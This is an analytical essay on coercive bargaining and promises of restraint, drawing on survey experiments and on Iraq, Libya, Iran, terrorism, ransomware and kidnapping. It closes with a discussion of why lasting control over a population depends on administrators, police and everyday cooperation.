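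In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) argued that states often refuse demands from much stronger opponents because they fear that a reputation for giving in would invite more demands. A coercer that understood this fear could win compliance by asking for less or offering something in return. Sechser argued that strong coercers fail partly because military strength makes them more likely to underestimate how much the target values its reputation, so they offer too little. His example was Finland's refusal of Stalin's demands in 1939.

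Sechser later used a version of his bargaining model with two disputes to work out the target's side of this. Suppose again that a coercer has a 70 percent chance of winning a war over a province, and that the target's losses from the fighting would equal 20 percent of the province's value. If this were their only dispute, the target would give up as much as 90 percent of the province to avoid war.

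Now suppose that a second dispute may follow, over something worth half as much as the province after allowing for the chance that the dispute never happens. If the target gives in now, the coercer will learn that war would hurt it badly and will demand 90 percent again. If the target fights, the coercer will take it for a tougher opponent, whose losses would be only 10 percent, and will demand 80 percent. Fighting now saves the target 10 percent of the second prize, which is worth 5 percent of the province, so it will refuse any demand for more than 85 percent. It refuses the demand for 90 percent, which it would otherwise have accepted, only because it may face the same coercer again.

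Sechser (2018), in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, tested the idea on more than 200 coercive threats and found support for it. States were more willing to give in when they had less reason to expect further challenges. According to Cebul and colleagues, he also found that targets resisted more when the coercer was nearby, had attacked them before or could send forces over long distances. This is notable because these qualities should also make a threat more believable, which would push targets towards complying. But Sechser acknowledged that his data could not directly prove that distrust was the cause.

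Cebul and colleagues think the target may have a simpler reason to refuse. It may expect the coercer to pursue intolerable demands whether or not it complies, and want to keep what it has for as long as possible. Complying does not make this target any safer, so t and u are nearly the same. In Sechser's account, complying has another disadvantage, F, because the target could have discouraged the next demand by fighting. The coercer might satisfy Sechser's target by paying it more, but a payment would not reassure a target that had already concluded it could not avoid an attack.

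Treisman (2004) argued that the common presumption against appeasement is "far too strong". A target that uses up its army fighting one challenger may have little left to deter the next, so refusing a demand can also invite more. Goliath's curse should therefore be strongest when the target expects to deal with the same coercer repeatedly and could withstand at least one fight with it.

*Cheap Threats* (2016), by the political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, offers another explanation for why strong states' threats fail. She argued that the United States can now use force with so little sacrifice that its threats no longer show how determined it is. She found that American compellent threats succeeded 55 percent of the time during the Cold War and 25 percent afterwards. In *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Sechser pointed out that she had only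 19 cases, and that reclassifying three doubtful ones reduced the Cold War rate to 27 percent. He also asked why anyone would doubt that a state would use force if doing so required so little sacrifice.

When a coercer can do harm easily, its target may have more reason to doubt the promise of restraint than the threat. If punishing people takes a lot of resources, the coercer saves some by stopping once they give in, so the target can count on the coercer's self-interest. A coercer that needs almost no resources to do harm saves little by stopping, so the target needs some other reason to believe that it will stop.

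### An experiment on power and restraint

In historical cases, a coercer's strength and its past behaviour often go together, so their effects are hard to separate. Cebul and colleagues separated them in a survey experiment in March 2018 with a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance.

Each person read about an imaginary crisis in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over a group of islands that Japan administers, called the Diaoyu in China and the Senkaku in Japan. The Chinese leader said he looked forward to peaceful relations but threatened "active measures" if the United States refused. American experts in the story said that China would provoke American forces in the East China Sea to pressure them into leaving the region.

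The researchers then varied two details at random. The first was whether the United States or China was militarily superior in the region. The second was how China had behaved since agreeing with Vietnam in 2020 to divide the Paracel Islands. Some people read that China had kept to the agreement for five years, and others that it had pressed Vietnam for more concessions.

The participants then answered as if they were policy advisers. They judged how likely China was to carry out its threat if the United States refused, and how likely it was to challenge American forces later even if the United States gave in. They also chose one of four responses to the demand, ranging from accepting it to rejecting it at all costs. The table shows how much the average answers changed, before the researchers adjusted for the participants' backgrounds.

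| Average answer | When China was the stronger side | When China had kept its earlier agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in China's threat (five-point scale) | Rose by 0.40 | No significant change |
| Belief in China's promise (five-point scale) | Fell by 0.18 | Rose by 0.34 |
| Willingness to resist (four-point scale) | Fell by 0.18 | Fell by 0.29 |

Greater power made China's threat more believable and its promise of restraint less so, as the theory predicted. A record of restraint made the promise more believable and, in the researchers' full model, made people about 13 percent less willing to resist. That record had no significant effect on how seriously they took the threat. So the assurance dilemma does not apply to everything a coercer might do, and a coercer may be able to build a reputation for keeping its agreements without looking weak.

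But greater power still lowered resistance on balance. People trusted a stronger China less, which made them somewhat more willing to resist, but their greater fear of the threat outweighed this effect. The experiment therefore supports the idea that power weakens promises, but the stronger coercer would have done better than the weaker one in this scenario. The invented numbers in the first table, where the stronger coercer fails, are an example of a possible outcome, not the usual one.

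Cebul and colleagues suggest that the balance could change if the threat were already highly believable. The typical person in their survey thought China was about as likely as not to carry out its threat, so greater power could still make the threat much more frightening. Because t cannot rise above 1, more power can hardly raise it once a target is nearly certain that the attacker can and will punish defiance, but more power can still raise u. The experiment did not test a coercer that strong. If the reasoning is right, an attacker with overwhelming force would gain little from more weapons, and its success would depend mainly on whether people believed it would spare them.

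The effects were also modest. China's record accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation in people's willingness to resist. Even among those who read that China had kept its agreement, the average belief in its promise was only around the middle of the scale, perhaps because they knew of just one earlier agreement. The demand was also unusual because it concerned islands that the United States does not own or administer, so Americans would lose less by conceding them than by giving up their own land. People with more to lose might have reacted differently to both details.

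### What a public survey can show about leaders

Cebul and colleagues tested their theory on ordinary Americans, who do not decide how their country responds to an ultimatum. They acknowledge that a sample of policymakers would have been better, but argue that the public provides a harder test. To worry about a coercer's promise, people have to think ahead to what the coercer will do after they give in, and earlier research suggests that political elites are more patient and better at this kind of reasoning. If the public takes the promise into account, leaders probably do too. The researchers found similar results among the participants who most resembled policymakers, although these participants had never had to make such a decision.

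Studies that run the same experiments on elites and ordinary citizens offer some support for this. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, re-examined Kertzer's analysis of such studies. Kertzer had found a significant difference between the experiments' effects on the two groups in only 19 of 162 comparisons. Elite samples are often very small, so some real differences may have gone unnoticed. Even so, the result makes it less likely that leaders would react to a record of restraint in the opposite way from the public.

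Public opinion can also influence leaders directly, but they can respond only to what they believe the public thinks. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared seven pairs of surveys covering 4,852 American foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. A president could therefore misjudge how much resistance voters would support, so a change in public opinion might not lead to the same change in policy.

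Leaders may also have different things to fear from a surrender than their people do, so a coercer could convince a population that it will be safe without convincing the ruler who has to sign. Cebul and colleagues mention Venezuela, where the government and its military allies may have been reluctant to give up power because they could be prosecuted for human rights abuses. Promising ordinary citizens that they would be safe would not have removed that risk.

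## How coercers have made their promises believed, and how they have failed

Pauly studied how the governments of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran judged the promises of states that pressed them to give up nuclear weapons programmes. He used archives, interviews and recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings to find out what leaders thought would happen if they gave in.

Pauly argues that a coercer can make its promise more believable in three ways. It can attach each demand to a separate punishment, so that meeting one demand ends some of the pain. It can control "spoilers", meaning allies, legislators or officials who might punish the target anyway. And it can show the target what it already knows, so that a confession reveals little new.

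### Iraq and the inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations kept economic sanctions on Iraq and demanded that it declare and destroy its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The sanctions were supposed to end once Iraq complied. Iraq had destroyed its stocks by 1992, but it kept hiding much of what it had done before the war.

The recordings show Saddam and his advisers discussing how much to admit. In May 1995 Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law, advised him not to reveal that Iraq had loaded biological agents into weapons. In August Kamil fled to Jordan and told the inspectors about it. Iraqi officials then packed boxes of weapons documents into a henhouse on Kamil's chicken farm, hinted that the inspectors should look there, and blamed him for hiding them. The CIA later judged this a genuine attempt to disclose the truth while saving face.

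Iraq became more open once it believed that its enemies already knew its secrets, as Pauly's third remedy would predict. But confessing brought it more scrutiny and no relief. The documents revealed work that the inspectors had not suspected. The inspectors concluded that Iraq was good at deceiving them, began investigating how it hid its work, and asked to visit more military sites and Saddam's palaces.

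The American government also undermined the promise. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. In October 1998 Congress made Saddam's overthrow official policy. Saddam told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". In the decision rule, the chance of harm was about the same whether he complied or not. Iraq had already stopped cooperating with the inspectors that August, and in December American and British aircraft bombed it for four days. Iraq still refused to let the inspectors back in.

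Other explanations besides distrust are possible. If the United States wanted Saddam gone, its demand was too large for any promise to help. It may also have stopped trying to coerce him. Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to the first President Bush, later said the sanctions had worked because Saddam never rebuilt his army, which sounds more like brute force than coercion. After his capture, Saddam told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react to his keeping inspectors out. That would have given him a reason to stay secretive even if he had trusted the United States.

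In November 2002, under threat of an American invasion, Iraq let inspectors return. Pauly concedes that his theory cannot explain this, since nobody had made the promise of restraint any more believable. Readmitting the inspectors did not save Saddam. In March 2003 the United States gave him 48 hours to leave the country, though President George W. Bush had said privately that American troops would go in even if Saddam left.

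### Libya's bargain and its end

In 1988 Libyan agents blew up an American airliner over the Scottish town of Lockerbie. For the next decade the United States wanted Muammar Qaddafi, Libya's ruler, out of power, which left little to bargain over. In 1998 the United States and Britain separated their demands. The United Nations would end its sanctions if Libya surrendered two suspects for trial, while the American sanctions would stay until Libya dealt with its weapons programmes. Libya handed over the men in April 1999 and the United Nations suspended its sanctions, so Qaddafi had seen one promise kept before he had to decide about his weapons.

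In early 2003 Muammar Qaddafi's son Seif approached British intelligence about a deal. The British and American governments hid the talks from almost anyone who might wreck them, including Israel and John Bolton, the State Department's hard-line arms control chief. Just before the first meeting, at a Geneva hotel, the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak walked into the breakfast room where the CIA's negotiator was waiting. The negotiator's British colleague rushed off to steer the Libyans to another floor.

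Libya kept denying that it had a nuclear weapons programme. In October the CIA and Britain's MI6 stopped a ship bound for Libya and removed five containers of parts for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Bolton wanted to announce the seizure, but the agencies told Libya's intelligence chief privately, and Libya let inspectors in within two weeks. In November the agencies gave the intelligence chief a recording of the head of the Libyan programme talking to the Pakistani smuggler A. Q. Khan. In December the Libyans handed over designs for a nuclear warhead. Seif later said that keeping the seizure quiet had persuaded his father that the two governments were not looking for an excuse to attack.

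Vice President Dick Cheney credited the capture of Saddam Hussein, often pointing out that Qaddafi gave up his weapons five days after American soldiers caught Saddam. Pauly replies that the Libyans had revealed their most secret work before the capture, and that the capture made Qaddafi hesitate until the British prime minister, Tony Blair, telephoned to reassure him.

This answers the argument about the five days, but the invasion of Iraq may still have frightened Qaddafi. The talks began in March 2003, when American troops were already massed near Iraq. Sanctions had also hurt him, and Libya was producing half as much oil as at its 1970s peak. Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Libyan officials, thinks the nuclear project was more a plan than a programme, in which case Qaddafi gave up less than he seemed to. Pauly admits there is little direct evidence of how Libyan leaders understood the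 signals meant to reassure them.

The promise held for about seven years. The United States lifted most of its sanctions and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006, and Britain and Libya pledged in writing not to use force against each other. Then in 2011 Qaddafi's army moved to crush an uprising. American, British and other aircraft bombed the army, and rebels killed Qaddafi that October.

Memoirs by President Barack Obama and his advisers suggest that when they debated whether to intervene in Libya in 2011, they were thinking about a possible massacre and hardly discussed the 2003 bargain. Nobody had promised to protect Qaddafi while he attacked his own people, and the United States had never put a security guarantee in writing. Other governments could still conclude that disarming had left Libya open to attack. North Korea's foreign ministry said that year that disarming Libya had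 been a way of preparing to invade it.

### Iran's deal of 2015

Iran nevertheless accepted a similar bargain four years after Qaddafi's death. It agreed to remove two-thirds of its centrifuges, ship out nearly all its enriched uranium and allow intrusive inspections. In exchange, the United States and five other powers would lift their nuclear-related sanctions.

Working out which sanctions were "nuclear-related" was difficult, because the United States had also imposed sanctions over terrorism, missiles and human rights since 1979. It had punished Iran's central bank for money laundering, though Gary Samore, a former American official, said the real target was the nuclear programme. The negotiators compromised by leaving the bank's money-laundering label in place but unfreezing its foreign assets. The agreement also barred the United States from bringing back the same sanctions under another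 name.

Congress was the main domestic threat to the Iran nuclear deal. Obama lacked the Senate votes for a treaty, so his officials negotiated a law under which the deal would stand unless Congress voted it down, and he could veto such a vote. His officials also tried to stop Israel from bombing Iran. They withheld the tanker aircraft and heavy bombs Israel would need, and for a time they sent a senior official there almost every week, because an attack during a visit would have been embarrassing. By mid-2012 the Israeli debate over an attack had died down. Iran entered serious talks after that, which counts against the view that the Israeli threat brought it to negotiate.

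There is less evidence for the third remedy. Pauly compared UN inspectors' detailed 2011 report on Iran's past weapons work with files that Israeli agents stole from Iran in 2018. He concluded that the side negotiating with Iran had known about most of this work before the deal and had chosen not to press for more information. But no declassified record shows American negotiators sharing this evidence with Iran, so we can't tell whether it reassured anyone in Tehran.

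Iran had other reasons to agree. Its economy shrank by 9 percent between 2012 and 2014, and Hassan Rouhani won the presidency in 2013 after promising to seek relief from sanctions. That August the United States offered to consider letting Iran keep enriching a little uranium, which made the demand smaller. Pauly accepts that all this mattered but thinks it was not enough, because Iran refused to yield when equally painful sanctions returned in 2018. The comparison is imperfect, since the United States was by then asking for more. Iran had also scaled back its weapons work in 2003, after the invasion of Iraq, without receiving any real assurance. Pauly counts that episode against his theory.

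The promise depended on the next American president keeping it. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that a future president could cancel the deal with "the stroke of a pen". The American negotiators expected the other powers to make cancelling it difficult. But President Donald Trump withdrew in 2018, although inspectors were reporting that Iran had kept within the limits. He also threatened to punish foreign companies that did business in Iran, so the Europeans could not keep providing the deal's benefits. Iran began breaking the limits the next year.

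### The war of 2026

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran while American and Iranian negotiators were preparing for another round of talks, and the United States joined in by bombing three nuclear sites. On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. According to ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026), a ceasefire followed in April and a memorandum of understanding on 17 June. The memorandum ended an American naval blockade, allowed Iran to sell oil and reopened the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran had largely closed. The United States and Iran then had 60 days to negotiate a permanent agreement.

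The bargain lasted only a few weeks, partly because its wording was ambiguous. Iran had agreed to use its "best efforts" to give commercial ships safe passage, as The National's *US-Iran memorandum promised 60 days of calm* (2026) explained. Iran thought this let it supervise the traffic, while the United States thought ships could go where they liked. On 25 June an Iranian drone hit a cargo ship in the strait, after Iran had warned vessels not to use a route overseen by the American military. The United States bombed Iran the next day. Further attacks and reprisals followed until the United States withdrew the permission to sell oil and restored the blockade, according to WTOP News' *The US and Iran have blown past red lines* (2026).

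By this point the two countries were coercing each other, Iran by threatening shipping and the United States by bombing and blockading. Each therefore needed a promise from the other, and each accused the other of breaking the agreement first. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, asked in a November interview why his government should sign a deal that might be broken within two months (Asianet Newsable, *Tehran Demands Guarantees Before Any Future Agreements With Washington*).

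Araghchi had an obvious interest in blaming the United States. Gulf News' *Why the US–Iran deal collapsed* (2026), drawing on Iranian and Arab officials and intercepted messages, reported instead that Iran's hard-liners treated the deal as a "tactical pause" and used it to build missiles and drones. The same officials said the hard-liners suspected the deal was a trick to buy time for a larger attack on Iran. If so, their bad faith came partly from distrust. A government that expects to be attacked anyway will use a truce to prepare, and the other side will see its preparations as proof that it never meant to keep the deal.

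On 4 December the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council said the strait would stay closed until the United States met seven conditions. Iran has not published the full list, but Asharq Al-Awsat's *Pezeshkian Wants a “Peaceful Solution”* (2026), drawing on other Iranian statements, reported that it includes guarantees against further attacks.

### Terrorist groups and their demands

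Unlike Aum Shinrikyo, most terrorist groups tell governments what they want, but they seldom get it. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), the political scientist Max Abrahms examined the 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001. He listed 42 policy objectives for these groups and found that they had achieved three, or 7 percent. In those three cases, Hezbollah drove foreign peacekeepers and later Israeli troops out of southern Lebanon, and the Tamil Tigers won control of part of Sri Lanka. Groups that attacked civilians more often than military targets never succeeded.

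Abrahms thinks people infer what a group wants from what it does, and he found evidence of this in an experiment on a national sample of adults. Al-Qaeda's demands included the withdrawal of American troops from Saudi Arabia, but after the attacks of 11 September 2001 many Americans believed it wanted to destroy their society. A government that believes this has no reason to make concessions, because it expects the killing to go on anyway. In 2013 Abrahms used the term "credibility paradox" for the way extreme violence makes a group's threat more believable but its promise to stop less believable.

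Cebul and colleagues agree that such promises matter, but object that Abrahms's account does not allow for a violent group that people have learned to trust, because it holds that any escalation that strengthens the threat must weaken the promise. Abrahms also attributes the target's distrust to a mental shortcut, whereas Cebul and colleagues argue that even a coldly calculating government would worry about what the group will do next.

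Other researchers count successes differently. Robert Pape's *The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism* (2003) found that six of 11 completed suicide bombing campaigns between 1980 and 2001 were followed by significant policy changes in the direction the attackers wanted. He counted partial Israeli withdrawals from Gaza and the West Bank in the 1990s, though Hamas was fighting for far more. Abrahms replied that most of the campaigns Pape studied targeted just a few countries.

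Jakana Thomas found in 2014 that rebels in African civil wars won more concessions, and were more likely to be invited to negotiate, when they carried out more terrorist attacks. In 2015 Page Fortna found that rebels who used terrorism were less likely to win their wars. Both could be right, because a place at the negotiating table is much easier to grant than a new state. The effect of terrorism is also hard to separate from the traits of the groups that use it, since weak groups with enormous demands would probably fail whatever methods they chose.

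### Ransoms and repeat business

Criminals who demand money ask for much less, but they too need their victims to believe their promises. In May 2017 hackers linked to North Korea spread WannaCry, a program that locked the files on about 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 per computer to unlock them. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the concluding chapter of Pauly's book, reports that only about 300 victims had paid after a week. The hackers made little effort to restore files, and victims guessed this. Some victims presumably had copies of their files or no files worth $300, so distrust explains only part of the low number.

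Gangs that plan to stay in business have a reason to keep their promises. Suppose a gang could get another $1 million by breaking its word to a company that has already paid. It expects 50 more victims to pay $200,000 each, but a fifth of them would refuse if they learned of the cheating. Cheating would then cost the gang $2 million in lost ransoms, so it would make more money by keeping its promise. If the police were closing in and the gang expected only ten more payments, cheating would cost it just $400,000, and it would make more money by breaking its word.

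In 2024, Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical payments, paid a $22 million ransom to a gang known as ALPHV, whose operations the FBI had disrupted a few months earlier. ALPHV kept the money and disappeared without paying the partner who had carried out the attack. The partner said he still had the stolen data, and a second gang then demanded another payment for it.

Victims also find some promises easier to check than others. A company soon learns whether the key it bought unlocks its files, but it can't see whether a gang has deleted the data it stole. When British police and their partners took over the LockBit gang's systems in February 2024, they found data belonging to victims who had paid to have it deleted. Because victims couldn't check, LockBit could break that promise for years without discouraging others from paying.

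Fewer victims now pay ransomware gangs. Coveware, a firm that negotiates with the gangs, reported that about 85 percent of its clients paid in early 2019 and 25 percent at the end of 2024. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransomware payments fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024. Distrust of the gangs' promises probably explains some of the decline, as do better backups and police work.

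It helps kidnappers that a family can see whether the hostage comes home. Somali pirates usually released ships and crews after the owners paid, and later owners knew this. In *Kidnap* (2019), the economist Anja Shortland describes how insurers and their professional negotiators help keep the ransom trade orderly. They hold ransoms down and deal repeatedly with kidnappers in the same regions, so a gang that kills a hostage after payment puts its future income at risk.

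### Ways to make restraint believable

A reputation for restraint works best when future targets can see whether the coercer kept its word and the coercer cares what they think. Criminals who are about to retire lose this incentive to keep their word. Governments have a similar problem because their leaders change. Obama's officials were not thinking about Bush's bargain with Libya, and Trump had campaigned against Obama's bargain with Iran.

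A leader can also make the promise in public, so that breaking it would be embarrassing at home. Cebul and colleagues doubt that this embarrassment has much effect, but a public promise can still matter. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President John F. Kennedy publicly pledged not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles. He also secretly offered to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* cites Soviet archives showing that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was preparing to accept the pledge without the withdrawal from Turkey.

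Third parties can help if they have a way to make the coercer keep its word. Qatar helped broker the 2026 memorandum between the United States and Iran but could not enforce it, and Iran attacked Qatar when the fighting resumed. A group of states that can withhold something the coercer wants might do better. Business Today's *Gulf states plan multipronged peace deal* describes a proposed non-aggression pact among eight countries in the region, which might make it easier for Iran to consider nuclear concessions.

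The two sides can also divide a bargain into small steps, so that neither loses much if the other cheats. Before the 2015 deal, Iran agreed to stop enriching uranium above 5 percent and to install no new centrifuges, and in return it got access to $7 billion of its frozen money over several months. Each side could see that the other was complying before it risked more. In September 2026 American and Iranian negotiators tried this approach again when they discussed reopening the Strait of Hormuz in phases and ending the blockade, according to The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026). They still had to settle who would move first. An Iranian official offered to reopen the strait within four days instead of seven, but only after the sanctions were lifted.

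Small steps don't help much with a concession that cannot be divided or reversed, such as a ruler giving up power. The coercer also has to take its own steps on time. Research by Andrew Miller, which Pauly cites, found that armed groups attacked civilians less after the International Criminal Court indicted people linked to them, but returned to their earlier behavior when the court did not lift the indictments.

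A coercer's promise not to punish is most convincing when he gives up the means to do it. A kidnapper does this when he releases the hostage. States rarely go so far, but they can make a punishment harder to repeat. The European Union needed the agreement of all its members to impose sanctions on Iran, so once it had lifted them it could not easily bring them back. The American president mostly suspended sanctions with waivers that had to be renewed, so a successor could restore the sanctions by not renewing the waivers.

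A coercer that gives up its weapons before the target complies has no threat left, but if it keeps them until afterwards, the target has to trust it not to use them. The target may also want to keep something in reserve, so that it still has leverage if the coercer breaks its promise. In November Araghchi said that Iran would negotiate over its stockpile of highly enriched uranium but would not send it out of the country.

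## Why lasting control needs administrators and everyday cooperation

A coercer who demands a single concession may need only a handful of people to agree. Libya's nuclear programme ended because Qaddafi and a few officials decided to end it. A ruler who wants to collect a country's taxes, keep its electricity on and maintain public order needs millions of people to do particular things every day.

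Much of this work depends on things the ruler doesn't know. An engineer at the waterworks knows which pump is about to fail, and a village tax clerk knows who is hiding a good harvest. The ruler can order the engineer to keep the water running but can't tell her how. If she does only what her orders specify, the pump may break, and nobody can show that she disobeyed. Trade unions sometimes use this tactic, called working to rule, and it can slow a railway almost as badly as a strike.

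Supervising everyone takes a lot of people too. Suppose a ruler has 2 million public employees, and each makes 20 decisions a day that matter to him, or 40 million in total. If an inspector can check 200 a day, checking them all takes 200,000 inspectors, plus more people to check the inspectors. With 2,000 inspectors, he could instead check one decision in a hundred and punish bad work severely. But spot checks work only if the inspectors can recognise bad work and report it honestly, so he still depends on people who know more than he does.

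### Where a ruler's power comes from

In *The Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, written in the early 1550s, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie asked why so many people obey a single tyrant. He answered that people submit at first because of force, but those born later obey willingly because they have known nothing else. He thought a tyrant would fall without violence if people simply stopped serving him, but he also saw that many would keep serving. A tyrant's favourites share in his profits and have followers of their own, who have followers in turn, so a large network of people has an interest in keeping him in power.

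Nearly two centuries later, the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers have only opinion to support them. He applied this even to military despotisms. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards by their opinions.

The American political scientist Gene Sharp turned this idea into a theory of how unarmed people can defeat a government. He began from the observation, in an extract published by the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict (2016), that a ruler has no more power in his own body and mind than anyone else. The rest must come from society. Sharp, in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, and his earlier books listed six sources:

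- authority, which is people's acceptance that the ruler has a right to command them
- human resources, meaning how many people obey or help the ruler, and how they are organised
- the skills and knowledge of those people
- intangible factors, such as habits of obedience or a shared faith
- material resources, such as property, money and natural resources
- sanctions, meaning the punishments the ruler can use against people who disobey

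Even the sanctions depend on other people, because somebody has to make the arrests and guard the prisons. Sharp concluded that subjects can weaken a ruler by withdrawing their cooperation. Brian Martin, in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, objected that dividing society into rulers and subjects leaves out much of how power works. A middle-ranking official, for example, takes orders from some people and gives them to others.

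A ruler can also depend on the whole population without depending on any one person in it. Suppose the police can arrest 1,000 people a day. If 1,000 people refuse to pay their taxes, the police can arrest them all that day, but if a million refuse, each has only a one in a thousand chance of being arrested that day. Everyone might be willing to refuse if a million others did, but if nobody is willing to go first, the taxes keep coming in. The ruler has to stop people from acting together, even if he doesn't make them content. For that he needs police who will make the arrests, which is Hume's point about the guards.

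### Giving orders and getting them carried out

In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguished two kinds of power that rulers can have in very different amounts. Despotic power is what they can do without routinely negotiating with the rest of society. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its territory. Mann compared despots to the queen in Lewis Carroll who shouts "Off with his head!" She can have anyone nearby beheaded, but she has trouble getting at people out of her sight.

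Many ancient emperors had great despotic power but little infrastructural power. A modern democracy cannot lawfully execute a critic on a whim, but it can collect income tax from nearly every worker's wages before they are paid.

An attacker's weapons can give him despotic power within days. Infrastructural power depends on tax registers, roads, telephone networks and trained staff, so an attacker who destroys these while winning will have less of it afterwards. If he leaves them intact, he may inherit an apparatus that took generations to build, provided the staff keep coming to work. They may also gain some influence over him. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018) describes infrastructural power as reciprocal, because a state that works through firms and other organisations gives them bargaining power.

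### How a few thousand officials governed India

The British governed India with few of their own people. The Indian Civil Service, which supplied the senior administrators, never had more than 1,200 members, according to Ewing's *Administering India*. Times Higher Education's *Dances with wolves, rains and red tape* reports that just over a thousand of these men administered nearly 300 million people, or about one for every 300,000. Open Magazine's *The Un-Indian Civil Service* puts the total number of Britons living in India in 1931 at 168,000, including 4,000 in civil government and 60,000 in the army and police.

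Indians did most of the work of governing India under British rule. A British district officer was the virtual ruler of his district, but he worked with perhaps a few other Europeans and a staff of Indian officials and clerks, according to LSU Libraries' *People at home thought it was all play and no work*. Indians also made up most of the police and the army. In roughly two-fifths of the territory, the British left local princes on their thrones and supervised them.

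Mohandas Gandhi argued in *Hind Swaraj* that the English were in India not because of their strength but "because we keep them". In 1920 he tested this by asking Indians to leave government schools, courts and jobs. Many students and some lawyers did, but relatively few officials resigned. A clerk who resigned would have lost his salary and pension and been replaced. Gandhi called off the campaign in 1922 after a crowd killed a group of policemen, and the British stayed for another 25 years.

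Force also mattered. When much of the Bengal army rebelled in 1857, the British crushed the rebellion, partly with Indian soldiers who had stayed loyal. India therefore supports the claim that a small ruling group needs a lot of local help, but it gives much less support to La Boétie's hope that people can easily withdraw that help.

### How many soldiers and police a ruler needs

A ruler who cannot count on people to obey by habit needs many more armed men. James Quinlivan (1995), in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, gave military planners a rule of thumb for places with serious unrest, which is about 20 security personnel for every 1,000 inhabitants. For a country of 40 million, this works out as:

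**40,000,000 × 20 ÷ 1,000 = 800,000**

Holding down a world of about 8.3 billion people by this method would take about 166 million personnel, several times as many as serve in all the world's armed forces. An attacker would have to recruit most of them from the populations he was holding down, unless machines could do their work.

Events in Iraq seemed to fit the rule. In February 2003 General Eric Shinseki, the US Army's chief of staff, told the Senate that occupying the country would take several hundred thousand troops. Iraq had about 25 million people, so Quinlivan's ratio gives 500,000. The Bush administration rejected Shinseki's estimate, invaded with far fewer troops, and soon faced an insurgency.

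But the evidence behind the number is weak. Quinlivan drew it from a few cases, notably the British campaigns in Malaya and Northern Ireland. According to the foreword to McGrath's *Troop Density*, a US Army history, the figure rests on "some questionable assumptions". Governments also send more troops to places with more trouble, so it is hard to tell from outcomes how many troops were enough. The Dupuy Institute, a military research group, analysed 83 insurgencies, interventions and peacekeeping operations and found that outcomes were closely related to the ratio of troops to insurgents. Governments with more than ten troops per insurgent nearly always won, whatever the size of the population.

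In 1920, British India had about 310,000 police for more than 300 million people, or roughly one per 1,000. Even with the army added, the total was far below the rule of 20 per 1,000. So the ratio is better read as a rough guide to how large a force a ruler needs once people have stopped obeying. The ruler's methods also seem to matter. According to *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies*, foreign armies that tried to win people over needed fewer troops relative to the population than those that relied on coercion.

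All these figures cover only security. Eight hundred thousand soldiers could stop people from burning down a hospital, but they couldn't run it.

### Occupations that succeeded and failed

Military victory often fails to produce lasting influence even when the victor sends enough troops to occupy the country. Edelstein (2004), in *Occupational Hazards*, examined 24 completed military occupations since the Napoleonic Wars. He judged that seven had mostly succeeded, four had mixed results and thirteen had mostly failed. Six of the seven successes date from the end of the Second World War and the beginning of the Cold War. The other was the allied occupation of France after Napoleon's defeat.

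Edelstein counted an occupation as a success only if it protected the occupier's interests well after the troops went home and achieved enough to justify its costs. He classed the United States occupation of Haiti as a failure even though it lasted from 1915 to 1934. So his 54 percent failure rate does not measure how often occupiers lost control while they were there.

He found that occupiers did better when people thought they needed help to rebuild. Five of the seven occupations where the population wanted this help succeeded, while eleven of the thirteen where it didn't need the help failed. A shared enemy or a believable promise to leave also made people more patient. The promise to leave resembles the coercer's promise of restraint, since people have less reason to fight an army that they expect to go home.

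One of these findings counts against the view that destruction does little to bring control. Edelstein argues that a devastating victory helps the occupier, because it discredits the old government and leaves people unable to rebuild alone. In 1945 the Japanese largely accepted an American occupation, while Koreans, whose country had suffered much less in the war, wanted independence.

But after the destruction in Japan, the United States sent an initial force of 450,000 and stayed for nearly seven years. It kept Emperor Hirohito as a symbolic leader and governed mostly through the existing Japanese ministries. Japan also had a modern economy to rebuild and a powerful Soviet neighbour to fear. An attacker who only flattened a country would create a need for help without meeting it.

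Edelstein counted only occupiers who meant to leave. He excluded colonies, annexations, the German occupation of France and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. These are some of the most ruthless cases, and some of those rulers held on for decades. We therefore can't use his failure rate to predict the success of a ruler who intends to stay and is willing to kill people.

### Making a conquered economy pay

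In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), Peter Liberman studied several of the cases that Edelstein left out, including the German occupations of both world wars, the Japanese empire and Soviet domination of Eastern Europe. He concluded that a ruthless invader can exploit a modern industrial society by repressing opposition and compelling the defeated to collaborate, although many people had assumed that such a society was too complicated to exploit by force.

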